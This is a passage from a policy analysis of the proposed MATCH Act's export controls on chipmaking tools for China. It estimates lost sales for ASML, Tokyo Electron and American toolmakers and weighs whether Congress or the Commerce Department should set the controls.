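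JPMorgan's choice of 2028 makes sense. Under the June draft, ASML would probably not face the new rules before late August 2027. Chinese plants would have a strong incentive to buy before then, so ASML's sales in China might rise in 2027 before they fell.

### A worked example

The banks do not publish enough detail to show how the loss depends on the wording of the bill. A rough calculation can, if it starts from ASML's expected Chinese sales of €8.9 billion in 2026 and makes some assumptions:

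- Service accounts for €1.4 billion of the total, as in 2025, and machines for €7.5 billion.
- The exempt foreign-owned plants account for a tenth of both. That leaves about €6.7 billion of machines and €1.3 billion of service for Chinese-owned plants.
- Two-thirds of those machine sales, or €4.5 billion, are immersion scanners. The other €2.2 billion are dry scanners and measurement tools.

The first assumption follows from ASML's accounts, while the other two are guesses. The largest legal uncertainty is whether officials would put dry scanners on the countrywide list under the bill's general test. The lower figures below apply if officials leave them off the list, and the higher figures apply if they add them.

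| Sales lost per year | Introduced bill, lower | Introduced bill, higher | Committee version, lower | Committee version, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion | €3.6 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Dry scanners and other tools | €1.1 billion | €2.2 billion | €0.6 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Service | €1.1 billion | €1.3 billion | none | €1.3 billion |
| Total | €6.7 billion | €8.0 billion | €4.2 billion | €8.0 billion |
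| Share of ASML's 2026 sales | 15% | 18% | 9% | 18% |

Even if dry scanners stayed off the list, ASML could not sell them to plants covered by the separate plant ban. The example assumes that the plants covered by the introduced bill buy half of ASML's dry scanners and other tools, and that those covered by the committee version's narrower ban buy a quarter.

The lower figure for the committee version also assumes that a lenient administration would license one immersion scanner in five and all servicing. The higher figure assumes that BIS refuses every license, including those for servicing, as the committee version allows. The House committee's changes therefore reduced the smallest loss ASML can expect by more than a third but did not change the largest.

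The lower totals also depend on the guess about immersion scanners. If the scanners made up only half the machine sales to Chinese-owned plants, those totals would be about €6.2 billion for the introduced bill and €3.5 billion for the committee version. The higher totals would not change, because they include every machine.

At ASML's expected gross margin of 56 percent, losing €4.2 billion in sales would remove about €2.4 billion of gross profit, and losing €8 billion would remove about €4.5 billion. ASML expected to spend about €1.2 billion on research in the third quarter, or €4.8 billion a year at that rate. The company could easily afford the smaller loss. The larger one would nearly equal a year's research spending, but at its present profits ASML could absorb it without cutting research.

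### How ASML's shares moved

Baumgartner introduced the bill on the Thursday before Easter, so Amsterdam investors could first react on Tuesday 7 April. Kumar (2026) reported in *ASML stock tumbles as US bill threatens China chip tool sales* that ASML's shares fell 2.6 percent that day. Parameter reported that they were down 4.7 percent at their lowest and 4.1 percent later, so the two reports probably describe different times of day.

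If investors had been sure that the bill would pass and would permanently cut earnings by JPMorgan's figure of 10 percent, the shares should have fallen by about as much. The smaller drop suggests that investors doubted the bill would pass or expected other customers to buy the machines, but a single day's price cannot show which.

Investors reacted more strongly than they did to the bill when a rumour spread in July that China had made a breakthrough in DUV lithography. Shares in ASML and Applied Materials both fell about 7 percent during the day, according to 虎嗅网. This suggests that shareholders fear a Chinese competitor more than the loss of Chinese customers. If ASML is right that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking, the bill would also help create such a competitor, and a forecast of lost sales in 2028 covers only part of the cost.

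By the middle of October, ASML's shares had still risen 54 percent since the start of the year. They fell 3.9 percent on the day the company published its third-quarter results, but an index of American-listed chip companies fell 4.1 percent the same day, so the bill probably contributed little to the drop.

### Whether other customers would replace China

ASML cannot currently make enough machines to meet demand. In October it said its planned capacity would fall short in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers have started discussing machines for 2029 and 2030, and prepayments and similar liabilities on ASML's balance sheet have grown from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion since January.

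In these conditions, a ban on sales to China would partly change who buys ASML's scanners rather than how many it sells. The company can make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It plans to raise that number by 30 percent in 2027 and may raise it by another 30 percent in 2028, to about 220. If customers in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States want more scanners than ASML can make, they would take many of the machines meant for China. ASML has also agreed with its main customers on higher prices from 2027.

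The substitution would not be perfect. Many Chinese plants buy the older NXT:1980i, while a Korean memory maker may want a newer model, and ASML would need time to change what it builds. Dry scanners would be harder to sell elsewhere, because much of the boom is in advanced chips. ASML could not sell its service on machines in China to anyone else, but that loss would be modest beside its growth. Its worldwide service and upgrade sales should rise by about €4 billion in 2026, and that increase is around three times what it earns from service in China.

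In July Dassen repeated Wennink's argument that other regions would make the chips if China could not (*ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand*, 2026). China's trade figures partly support this. The country exported $257 billion of chips in the first eight months of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). If Chinese plants made fewer of these chips, foreign customers would have to buy them elsewhere. But the total includes chips from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, which the bill would spare. Huawei also could not simply order its AI chips from a plant in Taiwan.

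The argument's bigger weakness is that it depends on the AI boom. If AI investment slowed, Chinese orders could fill the gap, as they did in 2023, but a company that had lost the Chinese market would have unused factories and no large customer to replace the missing orders. Its loss might then approach the higher figures in the worked example.

ASML expects its total sales to grow by about €12 billion in 2026, more than it earns in China in a year. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill "disastrous for ASML", according to Xinhua, but that seems too strong at present. A ban that took effect during a downturn would be much more serious.

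### Why Nikon and Canon face different risks

The countrywide ban would affect both Nikon and ASML, since both make immersion scanners, but Nikon has far fewer such sales to lose. Nikon could not take over ASML's customers in China, because the ban covers every maker's scanners. It might even lose sales outside China, because chipmakers that now consider a Nikon when they cannot get an ASML scanner soon enough would have less reason to do so if ASML had spare machines originally meant for China.

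Canon does not make immersion scanners. Its finest conventional scanners use light of 248 nanometres with an aperture of about 0.86, so the formula in the Dutch rules gives:

0.25 × 248 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 72 nanometres

That is well above the 45-nanometre threshold, so Canon could keep selling these machines to ordinary Chinese plants unless officials listed dry scanners under the general test. Either way, it would lose sales to plants covered by the plant ban, including SMIC's older ones, which are likely customers for its machines.

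Canon's older types of scanner are probably the easiest for Chinese companies to copy, so officials might leave them off the list, or remove them at one of the yearly reviews in the committee version. But under the general test, officials could do so only once a Chinese company was making comparable machines in high volume. Canon would therefore regain the right to sell them in China only when it had a strong local competitor.

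Both companies also sell cameras and other products, so even a complete loss of Chinese lithography sales would hurt them less than it would hurt ASML.

### Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does. Its sales there were about ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2025, just over 40 percent of its total. Its losses under the bill are harder to estimate, because it sells many kinds of machine and the versions of the bill treat them differently.

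Of the bill's provisions, the plant ban would probably cost Tokyo Electron the most. The company's 2024 sales to restricted Chinese companies, $1.23 billion, are a rough guide to the amount, but that figure probably leaves out CXMT, which the Pentagon added to its list of Chinese military companies only in January 2025. CXMT has expanded quickly since then and needs the etching and deposition tools that Tokyo Electron makes. The sales at risk could therefore be well above $1.23 billion.

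The countrywide ban would affect Tokyo Electron less under the committee version, which lists fewer tools. But the company would also lose business indirectly, because it makes most of the world's tracks and a plant normally installs one beside each new scanner. A Chinese plant that cannot buy an immersion scanner does not need a track to go with it, even if Tokyo Electron is still allowed to sell one.

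Tokyo Electron, like ASML, could recover some of this from customers elsewhere. It would face more competition than ASML for those customers, because Lam and Applied Materials would be seeking the same orders.

### The American toolmakers

The three large American companies were already earning less in China before Congress considered the bill. The figures below include service and cover each company's financial year, which ends in October for Applied Materials and in June for the other two.

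| | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to China, 2025 | China's share of sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $10.1 billion | $8.5 billion | 30% |
| Lam Research | $6.3 billion | $6.2 billion | 34% |
| KLA | $4.2 billion | $4.0 billion | 33% |

The bill could put part of these companies' remaining $19 billion in sales at risk, and it would not restore their sales to the restricted customers they have lost. Supporters say the bill would help the companies, but any gain would be small compared with the sales they still have.

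The cost to equipment makers depends mainly on which tools officials list. Under the bill as introduced, Lam and Applied Materials could have lost ordinary Chinese plants as customers for many of their etching and deposition tools. Under the committee version, most of these tools would have to meet the general test before officials could list them. Lam could point to AMEC's and NAURA's etchers to argue that some of its own should stay off the list, but it would be uncomfortable telling Washington that its Chinese competitors had caught up.

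KLA may have the weakest case of the three against a ban. If officials share McGuire's low opinion of Chinese measurement tools, KLA's products meet the general test for a ban more clearly than Lam's etchers do. KLA's case would be stronger if officials accepted the more favourable view of those tools in American Affairs.

An equipment maker would immediately lose its Chinese buyers for any listed tool, while any gains from new plants outside China or a weaker Tokyo Electron would be indirect and slow.

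### Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers

ASML's suppliers would share its losses in proportion to what they contribute to its DUV scanners. Zeiss, which supplies the optics, would lose little if ASML sold the same number of scanners to other customers. It would lose more if officials listed its optics as components and restricted their sale to Chinese toolmakers.

Trumpf, a German maker of industrial lasers, has less at stake. Its main product for ASML is the laser that drives the light source in EUV scanners, and ASML is already barred from selling those scanners to China.

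Companies that sell replacement parts would find it harder to make up their losses. Cymer and Gigaphoton supply new lasers for scanners already in China, and they could not sell those lasers elsewhere unless scanners in other countries needed more. Cymer's loss would appear in ASML's accounts, and Gigaphoton would bear its own.

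## Whether Congress or the Commerce Department should set the controls

BIS now sets the rules on what equipment makers may sell to China, and it can rewrite them whenever the administration wants. The MATCH Act would put some of those rules into law. Supporters think officials have been too slow to tighten controls and too willing to use them in bargaining. Opponents argue that export rules need to change quickly and that a president needs room to negotiate with Beijing and US allies.

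### What the executive can do alone

Congress gave the executive its present powers to control exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it passed as part of that year's defence bill. The act sets broad goals and doesn't name any chipmaking machine or Chinese chipmaker. Its statement of policy favours controls that several countries apply together, and describes unilateral controls as less effective when buyers can get the goods elsewhere.

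Any administration can tighten or loosen the chip rules without a vote in Congress, as Tom's Hardware points out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can take a machine off its list, remove a company from the Entity List, exempt a country or suspend a rule. It can also leave a rule in place and grant more licences.

BIS can loosen export controls by changing how it reviews licence applications. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Exporters still needed a licence. The MATCH Act would write a presumption of denial for chipmaking machines into law, so BIS could not make the same change for them.

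### What the bill would fix and what it would leave open

| Decision | Now | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines to control | BIS decides | Congress sets a minimum list; officials judge other machines in a yearly review |
| How to review export applications | BIS decides | Presumption of denial, but officials decide who overcomes it |
| When to act on allied machines | No deadline | Day 240, or day 300 with the waiver |
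| Whether allies have done enough | BIS decides whom to exempt | Officials judge whether allied controls have "the same practical effect" |
| Which violations to pursue | BIS and prosecutors decide | No change |

The April House text ties both its minimum list and its definition of an advanced-node chip to the regulations as they stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not free a machine or a plant from the bill's controls by editing its own definitions. The drawback is that if memory makers found a way around the threshold for advanced DRAM, as they did before December 2024, BIS could update its own rules but not the definition in the statute.

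The bill sets minimum controls, so BIS could still impose stricter ones under the 2018 act. It would lose only the power to set weaker ones, and it could still make exceptions by granting individual licences.

Congress would have little control over those licences. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other chip bills in the defence package, would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced-chip sales, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act gives Congress no such power. Congress would depend on yearly reports and certifications, and the June draft lets officials submit several of these confidentially.

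### The case for writing controls into law

BIS updated its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024 but then, as ChinaTalk notes, made few changes to the equipment rules. It acted against particular buyers, such as Hua Hong, but its order to stop shipments to that company applied only to American suppliers, so Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still sell to it.

Supporters also cite the administration's decisions on AI chips. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall below the 2023 US limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Three months later the government said it would grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with China on rare-earth magnets.

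Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China followed in December 2025, in exchange for a 25 percent tariff, according to Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*. The first official confirmation that the chips were shipping there came at a House hearing in July 2026, according to the website Legis1. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling them in China by December, although it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

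Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, told a House hearing in November 2025 that Trump had turned export controls from a security tool into a negotiating tool (Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025)). Senate Democrats pressed the same issue in September 2026 as Trump met Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, who both sponsor the MATCH Act, were among the senators at their press conference.

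The H20 and H200 decisions show how this administration uses its discretion, but the MATCH Act would not have prevented either, because it covers machines and not AI chips. The administration has not reversed the main equipment controls, although ChinaTalk says it considered walking some back. It came closest in November 2025, when it suspended the rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, which had covered equipment among other goods. The evidence that it has not acted on machines is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has loosened controls on them.

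### When one department holds out

Officials can also delay a decision the president has already made. Caputo and Curi interviewed six unnamed people who knew of discussions about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They said Trump approved action in May, August and on 5 November 2026, but that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted. Lutnick reportedly warned that restrictions would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

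Bessent has confirmed part of this account on the record. He said on 13 November that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the affair, and that Commerce was in charge of the matter. Broadband Breakfast carried his remarks from the Associated Press in *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

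A legal deadline is meant to prevent this kind of delay, but the MATCH Act would leave most of the work to the same department, Commerce. The June draft would also let Commerce use the waiver without other departments' agreement, which would take a veto away from two of the departments that Bessent says wanted to act on Megaspeed.

### The administration's position

Trump does not appear to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act. Bessent came closest to stating one for the administration on 15 November, when Fox News asked him about the chip legislation in Congress. "We have all the rules we need," he said. "We just need them enforced." Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* that the legislation also covers chipmaking equipment, but Bessent did not mention the MATCH Act by name.

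His argument applies better to smuggled AI chips than to chipmaking machines. Selling a smuggled chip to a Chinese company already breaks US law, so enforcement could help. But enforcement would not stop ASML from selling older immersion scanners to ordinary Chinese plants, because those sales are legal. BIS has the power to change its rules for those scanners but has not used it.

Bessent has also thanked Congress for the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology. He said it was useful in negotiations to tell Chinese officials, "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill." According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act could help him in the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators are harder to push into a concession when their authority to make one is limited.

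In prepared remarks to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, Kessler said his bureau, BIS, was carrying out its mission "more strongly than ever" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Legis1 reports that members of both parties nonetheless criticised gaps in enforcement and the lack of new additions to the Entity List.

### The November rule on remote access

BIS made its largest recent change four months later, when it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops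 and social media companies use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced and promised in May 2025 to withdraw.

Moolenaar, one of the MATCH Act's cosponsors, called the Commerce Department's rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the summary of the rule's changes includes nothing on chipmaking machines, and the rule does not address the complaint about ASML and Tokyo Electron. The rule does show that the administration is willing to tighten controls during a truce with China, at least when Congress is threatening to act.

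### The case for leaving the decisions to officials

The executive can also move quickly. BIS filed the November rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public may comment for 60 days afterwards. Under the June draft, the MATCH Act's rules might not appear until late August 2027, almost 17 months after Baumgartner introduced the bill.

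But BIS could have acted quickly on foreign machines at any time since December 2024 and did not. The bill would leave BIS's existing powers alone, so the agency could still act faster than the statute requires. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to preserve those powers, but a weak reason to oppose a statutory minimum.

Technical expertise is a better argument for letting Commerce set the controls. A threshold for etching machines may depend on hole shape, speed and evenness, and BIS can correct a mistake in one by publishing a notice, while Congress has to pass another law. The bill's drafting problems show the risk of putting such details in a statute. Its deadlines fall in the wrong order, and the committee version requires a yearly report on "the controls described in subsection (b)(1)", a paragraph that describes no controls.

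The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have less of this expertise than it once did. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, linked its staffing gaps to layoffs and restructuring across the government, according to Medill on the Hill. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

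The MATCH Act's yearly reviews and its monitoring of allies would add to the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The administration has asked for $215 million more for BIS, but the committee version of the bill authorises no money for these tasks. It does require officials to let companies submit information in confidence, which would help officials with the technical questions.

A fixed list can also become outdated. If China learned to make good immersion scanners in volume, the ban on ASML's machines would protect Chinese scanner makers from competition and do little to slow Chinese chipmaking. If UBS's forecast is right, this could happen while the law is still in force.

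Opponents of a statute can also point out that presidents have secured export controls through negotiation. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation told a House subcommittee that Trump persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to block EUV sales to China (Ball (2025)). Trump needed no new law to do so. But a ban on servicing is harder to obtain, and years of talks have not produced one.

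Discretion also lets a president ease controls in exchange for something the United States needs, such as rare earths. Whether that is an advantage or the main danger depends on how much one trusts the president to make the trade. The bill would remove the most valuable equipment concessions from such talks, but Beijing could still ask for lenient licensing or slow enforcement.

### How earlier laws bound presidents

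ChinaTalk compares the bill to two laws from the 1970s. It argues that both took an issue out of the president's control, which made the issue harder for a foreign government to bargain over or blame on him, though the historical record is more mixed.

**The Jackson-Vanik amendment**, part of the Trade Act of 1974, denied normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which was making it hard for Jews to leave. In January 1975, Moscow refused to bring its 1972 trade agreement with Washington into force. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it recovered later in the decade. This history conflicts with ChinaTalk's claim that there was little blowback because Congress, not the president, had imposed the condition.

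The law did bind presidents in their dealings with the Soviet Union, but it let them waive the condition for any country if they found that doing so would promote freer emigration. Presidents renewed China's waiver every year from 1980 until Congress gave the country permanent normal trade status, which took effect in 2002. They renewed it even after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, when many members of Congress wanted to end or restrict it. The law also outlived its purpose, applying to Russia until 2012, two decades after Russians had become free to leave.

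**The Taiwan Relations Act** followed President Carter's decision to recognise Beijing in place of Taipei from January 1979. It commits the United States to provide the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". Three years later, Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated with Beijing over these sales, and said in a joint communiqué of August 1982 that it would not exceed recent levels and intended to reduce them gradually. This conflicts with ChinaTalk's account that the Act removed arms sales from negotiations with Beijing.

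The United States kept its commitment and never stopped selling arms to Taiwan. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. But the Taiwan Relations Act set no quantities or dates, so each president decided what to sell and when.

The MATCH Act is more specific than the Taiwan law, since it lists machines and sets deadlines. Its waiver is also much narrower than Jackson-Vanik's, because officials could use it only once and for no more than 60 days in the committee version. The bill's weak point is licensing, because a president who wanted to relax the controls could do so by approving licences one at a time, much as earlier presidents renewed China's trade status each year.

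A closer parallel is a 2011 sanctions law on Iran. Despite the Obama administration's objections, Congress used the NDAA, the annual defense policy bill, to threaten foreign banks with sanctions if they dealt with Iran's central bank. Banks could escape the oil sanctions if the State Department found that their country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. By the end of June 2012, the department had granted this exception to all of Iran's main customers, including Japan, India and China. Iran's oil exports still fell by roughly half, partly because of a separate EU embargo.

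That law worked because its test was flexible enough for allies to pass. The MATCH Act's "same practical effect" test could offer similar flexibility, but allies would have to do more to pass it. Japan only had to buy less Iranian oil, whereas the Netherlands would have to refuse nearly all sales of immersion scanners to Chinese-owned plants.

### Whether officials would meet the deadline

A president recently ignored a deadline that Congress had set in a law on Chinese technology. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the US market. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified progress towards a sale. Trump did not make that certification, but told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He renewed the order several times, and the owner completed a deal only in January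 2026.

The MATCH Act's waiver has a similar design, and officials could ignore it in a similar way. Courts would be unlikely to stop them, since the bill keeps export-control decisions outside ordinary court review. Congress would have to rely on hearings, budgets and publicity. It has been using hearings and publicity on AI chips. In November, House Foreign Affairs Republicans published data on every AI chip shipment to China that Commerce had approved, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026).

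Still, a deadline would make it harder for BIS to leave Dutch and Japanese machines alone by doing nothing, as it can now. Under the House texts, the bureau would have to certify that the allies had matched US controls or openly miss a legal deadline. That might lead a slow administration to act, but it might not sway a president determined to protect a deal with Xi.

### How long the law would last

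The Senate bill has no end date, while the House bill, both as introduced and in the committee version, would expire five years after enactment. ChinaTalk refers to the bill's "near permanence", and Tom's Hardware writes that any later relaxation would need an act of Congress. These descriptions fit the Senate bill better than the House bill.

If the final law keeps that clause and takes effect on 31 December 2026, it will expire on 31 December 2031. The rules would be due in late August 2027, so the new controls would be mandatory for about four years and four months. They would bind Trump for less than 17 months before his term ends in January 2029, and the next president for almost three years. The committee version schedules the last yearly review for about three months after the law would expire, presumably by mistake.

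The controls could outlast the law. BIS would probably also base its regulations on the 2018 act, which has no expiry date, so they could stay in force until BIS changed them. Once the law expired, though, BIS would no longer have to keep them.

The expiry date limits both the harm from an outdated list and what the law could achieve. The AI Futures Project expects China to lack a commercially useful 7-nanometre scanner of its own until about 2035. If that is right, China would still need foreign scanners when the law expired, and Congress would have to renew it or leave the decision on controls to the president at the time.
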